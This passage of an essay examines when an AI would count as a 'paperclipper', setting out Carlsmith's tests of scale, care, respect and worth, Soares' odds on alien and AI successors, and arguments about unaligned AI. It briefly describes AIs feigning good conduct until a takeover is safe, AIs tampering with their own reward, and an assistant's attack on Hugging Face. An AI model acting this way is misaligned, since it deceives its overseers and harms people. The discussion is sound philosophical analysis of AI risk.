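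| AI that accepts correction | While someone restrains it | In one respect | Only as instructed | Depends on its overseers |
| Present-day assistant | Yes | Perhaps | Mostly | Unknown |

### Too weak, or too easily satisfied

The bear that killed Treadwell passes only the test of scale. We can share a planet with bears because their abilities are limited, and a more powerful bear would fail this test too. In a footnote, Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky worries about "uplifting" animals, or making them far more intelligent. An uplifted bear might just want to eat babies, and an uplifted parasitic wasp might want to lay its eggs in everyone.

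Evolution falls outside the category because it never chooses a plan and so is not an agent, even though it has transformed the surface of the Earth without caring about anything on it. It also fits the test of worth badly, since it has produced both loving parents and parasitic wasps.

Corporations make plans, and people often compare them to paperclippers that want money. Suppose a factory can save £10 million by dumping waste in a river, with a 5 per cent chance of a £100 million fine. The expected fine is £5 million, so a company that cared only about profit would dump the waste. But a real company needs its employees to do the dumping, and some of them swim in the river. They may refuse or tell a newspaper. The company's restraint depends partly on the people inside it, so replacing them with obedient machines would bring it closer to a paperclipper.

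An agent that stops at "good enough" is usually safer than one that maximises, but it can still do harm. Suppose it needs at least 1,000 paperclips and regards every plan that produces them as equally good. It could buy some boxes from a shop or seize a factory that makes ten million. A maximiser would prefer the factory, while this agent is indifferent between the two. If three of ten workable plans would hurt somebody and it picks one at random, it has a three in ten chance of doing harm. Its designers could make it try harmless plans first, but that would mean giving it some respect for other people, which a modest goal does not provide.

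An AI that accepts correction lets people switch it off or change what it wants. If it values this as an end in itself, it gives weight to at least one human wish, so it is not perfectly indifferent, though it may be indifferent to everything else. It would accept correction even from a cruel overseer. And if it makes 10,000 decisions a day and its overseers can check 100 of them, it makes the other 9,900 by its own standards.

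Present-day assistants are far from having the power to remake the world, and they behave decently in most tests. They don't always respect what belongs to others, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Nobody knows what future such a system would build if it could, so its good conduct today doesn't settle whether that future would have any worth.

### Caring about people and taking their things

The clearest example of care without respect is a classical utilitarian with unlimited power, who values the villagers' happiness but might still turn them into hedonium. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser closely resembles this utilitarian, since both want to fill the universe with copies of one highly optimised pattern.

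The utilitarian might interfere with people long before converting their bodies. If Jim watches bad television every evening and would get more pleasure from Mozart, the utilitarian sees a loss that somebody ought to correct. Carlsmith traces this to ranking whole worlds by how good they are. Jim's evenings are part of the world, so any theory that does this will usually rank some ways of spending them above others. A theory could rank worlds only by whether people respect one another's boundaries, but such theories are rare.

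Whether to call this utilitarian a paperclipper depends on why we want to know. People who think happiness is good wherever it occurs would consider a universe of hedonium much better than one of paperclips. But the utilitarian would be about as dangerous as a paperclipper to anyone alive when it came to power.

In Yudkowsky's story *Three Worlds Collide*, humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children. These aliens might leave human property alone and still fail the test of respect because of how they treat their young. So we have to decide who counts as "others" before we can apply the test. By Carlsmith's account, the humans decide to intervene by force, but they also look for ways to save the children while preserving the aliens' culture. That would make little sense if the aliens were simply paperclippers, because paperclippers would have no culture that anyone would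 try to preserve.

A sadist isn't a paperclipper either, because he is hostile to people rather than indifferent to them. That doesn't make him any safer. A paperclipper that wants your steel may leave you alone if you hand it over and can still be useful. A sadist wants you to suffer, so you can't give him what he wants without being harmed. A paperclipper also stops hurting people once they are out of its way, whereas a sadist has a reason to keep them alive so that he can keep hurting them.

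The egoist is harder to classify. He wants a good life for himself and cares about nobody else, so he is an indifferent optimiser if he is powerful enough. Another complete egoist would see no value in his happiness and would therefore consider him a paperclipper, but someone who values any happy life would consider a universe containing one contented egoist a little better than a universe of paperclips. He may also be satisfied with limited resources, unless he wants power or copies of himself.

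### The humans who like paperclips

Carlsmith separates two worries that people often combine when they say an AI might have the wrong values. One is that the AI will kill everyone, steal their property and overthrow their governments. The other is that it will gain enough power for its values, rather than human ones, to shape the future, and that this future will be worth almost nothing.

To isolate the fear of losing the future, he imagines a group of humans who like paperclips. The group appeared in the 1960s, and its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding. They spend most of their spare money making paperclips. They are also cleverer, more productive and better organised than everyone else. Other people become richer and healthier by trading with them, and the group gradually gains more of the economy and more political influence. Within a few decades it will be more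 powerful than all other groups combined, just as new technology makes it possible to settle the stars.

Carlsmith stipulates that the group will never turn on anybody. Everyone else keeps a secure territory, enormous by today's standards, where they can have all the fun they like, but the group turns most of the rest of the universe into paperclips. He uses the philosopher Toby Ord's figure of roughly twenty billion galaxies within reach. If everyone else shared just one galaxy, they would be unimaginably rich but have only about one twenty-billionth of the total.

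These people pass the tests of care and respect but mostly fail the test of worth. Carlsmith thinks the result would be a catastrophic waste, but a very different kind of catastrophe from murder.

### Why liberal norms treat the two worries differently

Nearly every society forbids killing, theft and violent revolution, with some exceptions, and allows people to defend themselves against these acts. In Carlsmith's example, you may kill five people who break into your house to kill you if there is no other way to survive. But you may not run over five people on the road, even if you are being rushed to hospital and will die otherwise. In both cases five people would die so that you could live, but only the intruders are attacking you.

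An AI that tries to kill everyone is like the intruders, although Carlsmith adds that the moral story is complicated because people made the AI, perhaps without enough care. The humans who like paperclips have attacked nobody. Their neighbours dislike how they use their own property, but liberal societies usually expect people to tolerate that. Distant galaxies also do not already belong to those who would use them better. Carlsmith compares the dispute to two countries racing to settle an uninhabited territory, where each may try to get there first but may not bomb the other for trying.

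He therefore distinguishes between defending yourself, competing for resources, and using aggression to get more of what you value. If people treat every difference in values as grounds for force, they can expect either constant fighting or a world where the winners have made everyone alike.

One objection is that liberal tolerance developed in cases where it requires little sacrifice, such as putting up with a neighbour's noise music, and may not work when one hobby would use up twenty billion galaxies and leave almost nothing for anyone else. Carlsmith agrees that the stakes are huge. He also admits that basic legal rules are not enough for even a minimally good future, since every conscious being could die or lose its property through a series of legal transactions. His argument therefore allows outcompeting the humans who like paperclips, perhaps by taxing them, but not killing them.

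A more practical objection is that nobody could know that a real group or AI would stay this considerate. Carlsmith says he isn't predicting AIs of this kind. An AI that treated people well only because doing so served its other goals could imitate the group for as long as a takeover was too risky.

### What aliens might build

Soares has tried to put numbers on how good the future would be if other minds shaped it. Like Yudkowsky, he would welcome a future full of strange minds, but he expects AI to produce a "valueless wasteland" by default.

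In 2022 he gave rough odds, which he described as off the cuff, for what would happen if humans carried on indefinitely without building superintelligence. He put the chance that evolved aliens would eventually overpower humans at 50 per cent, the chance that an AI that had escaped its alien makers' control would do so at 30 per cent, and the chance that humans would keep their part of the universe at 20 per cent. He also guessed that about a third of technologically advanced alien species accidentally destroy themselves with AI.

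He thought a universe shaped by a randomly chosen alien species would probably be much better than an empty one, and that cruel aliens would be fairly rare. But he expected it to be worth far less than a universe shaped by humans with a well-aligned superintelligence, partly because the aliens might not be conscious. He gave a 25 to 33 per cent chance that many advanced alien species are conscious, rather than few. He also allowed about a one in four chance that his whole picture contained a huge mistake. He was more pessimistic about machines, and was about 90 per cent confident that if someone made hundreds of unrelated superintelligent AIs, fewer than 1 per cent would be conscious.

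To show that something can steer the world without having experiences, he imagines a time machine that performs a random series of actions. If the universe doesn't end up full of paperclips, the machine resets time and tries another series. It never thinks, plans or learns. But anyone living in the history it doesn't reset will see a series of astonishingly lucky actions overcome every obstacle to paperclips.

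The example shows that powerful optimisation doesn't logically require consciousness, but it is weaker evidence about real AIs, because nobody can build this machine. A planner that can't reset time has to model the world, and probably itself, and we don't know whether consciousness comes with that. One reader compared putting probabilities on such questions to writing fan fiction, since nobody has observed a superintelligence or explained why anything is conscious. Soares acknowledges that humans are a sample of one. His numbers are best read as a ranking, with humans above aliens and aliens well above AIs.

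Yudkowsky's estimates look gloomier, but they concern whether an agent would be nice, which is a different test. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* understands him to think that aliens might have a 5 per cent chance of being nice and AIs made by machine learning almost none, because human kindness depended on so many accidents. A species that exterminated everyone else it met would fail that test, but if it loved music and its own children, it could still build a future with some worth.

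### Successors made from human writing

Some people think the paperclipper has given AI successors an undeserved reputation. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that low estimates of their value often rest on a stereotype that any AI nobody has carefully aligned must have alien or random preferences. It bases this partly on the author's Twitter poll, which is slight evidence. A critic in the comments replied that most minds in the distant future will probably exist for non-economic reasons, so arguments about what AI workers would prefer may not be very informative. But he granted that none of his own considerations made a clear and strong case that unaligned AIs would be less valuable.

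A more detailed defence of AI successors starts from how developers build them. Different neural networks trained on data about the same world tend to represent it in similar ways, so AI successors may be less alien than the phrase "all possible minds" suggests. Some human traits may also be useful to any working agent. A language model that repeats a word several times becomes more likely to repeat it again, so an agent built from one needs something to break the loop. That mechanism could develop into something like boredom, which Yudkowsky feared most optimisers would lack. Developers also find early on that agents can tamper with their own reward, and they have to solve this before an agent can complete long tasks.

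One optimist who makes this case gives each desirable feature a rough probability:

| Feature of AI successors | Probability |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 80% |
| There are many separate minds | 90% |
| They care about one another, if they want to have fun | 99% |
| They get bored | 90% |
| They don't just tamper with their own rewards | 80% |
| They go on learning | 90% |

Multiplying the probabilities that each feature is present gives about 46 per cent, which he reduces to a third because the list of features is incomplete. To estimate the chance of a paperclipper, he multiplies the probabilities that each feature is missing and gets 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 4 in 10 million.

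This last figure is far too low. The calculation assumes that the features are independent, although the same training could remove several at once. It also counts a future as worthless only if every feature is missing. If value is fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, losing one essential feature could be enough, and on the optimist's own numbers the chance that at least one is missing is 54 per cent. More basically, a paperclipper could have every feature on the list. Conscious machines could enjoy one another's company, learn constantly, never get stuck in a loop, and spend their time making paperclips. Many people would value the machines' happiness, but being happy would not make the machines care about anyone else.

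The optimist accepts that the argument about similar representations also has a gap, because two agents can describe steel in the same way and want different things done with it. Readers added that developers struggle to reproduce even a model's personality across training runs. The optimist answered that this variation comes from reinforcement learning, which is less predictable than learning from a huge body of text. That answer is weaker if reinforcement learning determines more of what future agents want.

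In a 2018 essay, Christiano asked when an AI would be morally valuable even if nobody had aligned it. According to *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, he held that whether an AI deserves moral concern is related only in subtle ways to whether it would be a good successor to humanity. For example, a chicken's suffering matters, but few people would put chickens in charge of the galaxy. An AI could likewise deserve moral concern and still be a bad successor.

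He explored the question with simulated civilisations. People might simulate the evolution of intelligent beings, see how they behave, and consider letting a promising civilisation inherit the real world. One reader pointed out that the simulated beings might build a dangerous AI of their own. Stopping the simulation before then might leave too little time to learn how they would use power. Another reader argued that anyone who would rather hand them the universe than run a 10 per cent risk of extinction must already expect them to be more or less friendly. If so, they are a good successor because their values overlap with ours, and calling them "unaligned" is misleading.

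Christiano still strongly preferred an aligned AI, even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor. With an aligned AI, people could take longer to think and hand over power later if they wished, but they couldn't take power back from a successor that turned out to be a paperclipper.

### Choosing a test

Scale is the first consideration when deciding whether a system is safe to use this year, because a weak system can do only limited damage whatever its goals. Before making it much more powerful, we have to ask about its care and respect, and especially whether they would last once it had more power.

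Respect matters most when the question is whether different kinds of agent can live together. Yudkowsky once proposed that a fully controllable superintelligence should do what living humans would want if they were wiser and better informed, where those wishes agreed. Carlsmith asks why only humans should have a say if, by then, they share the world with AIs whose interests matter. If wanting different things were reason enough to exclude those AIs, it would also be a reason to exclude many humans. Carlsmith would still not tolerate agents that murder, torture or keep slaves. He is unsure whether an AI must be conscious to deserve respect.

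Worth is the right test for asking how much the universe would lose if an agent took it over, but using it to make decisions about survival can have alarming results. The optimist thinks that a conscious successor species which killed everyone might still achieve 70 per cent of what humans could have achieved, though he calls deliberately creating one an atrocity. Suppose he is right, and a government has to choose between two policies. One carries a 2 per cent chance of a war that kills half of humanity and ends industrial civilisation for good. The other carries a 5 per cent chance that such a species replaces us. If a ruined civilisation achieves almost nothing, the first policy loses 2 per cent of the future's expected value, while the second loses only 0.05 × 0.3 = 1.5 per cent. But the first kills 1 per cent of living people on average, and the second kills 5 per cent. A government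 that used only the test of worth would choose the second policy, even though it would kill five times as many of its own citizens on average.
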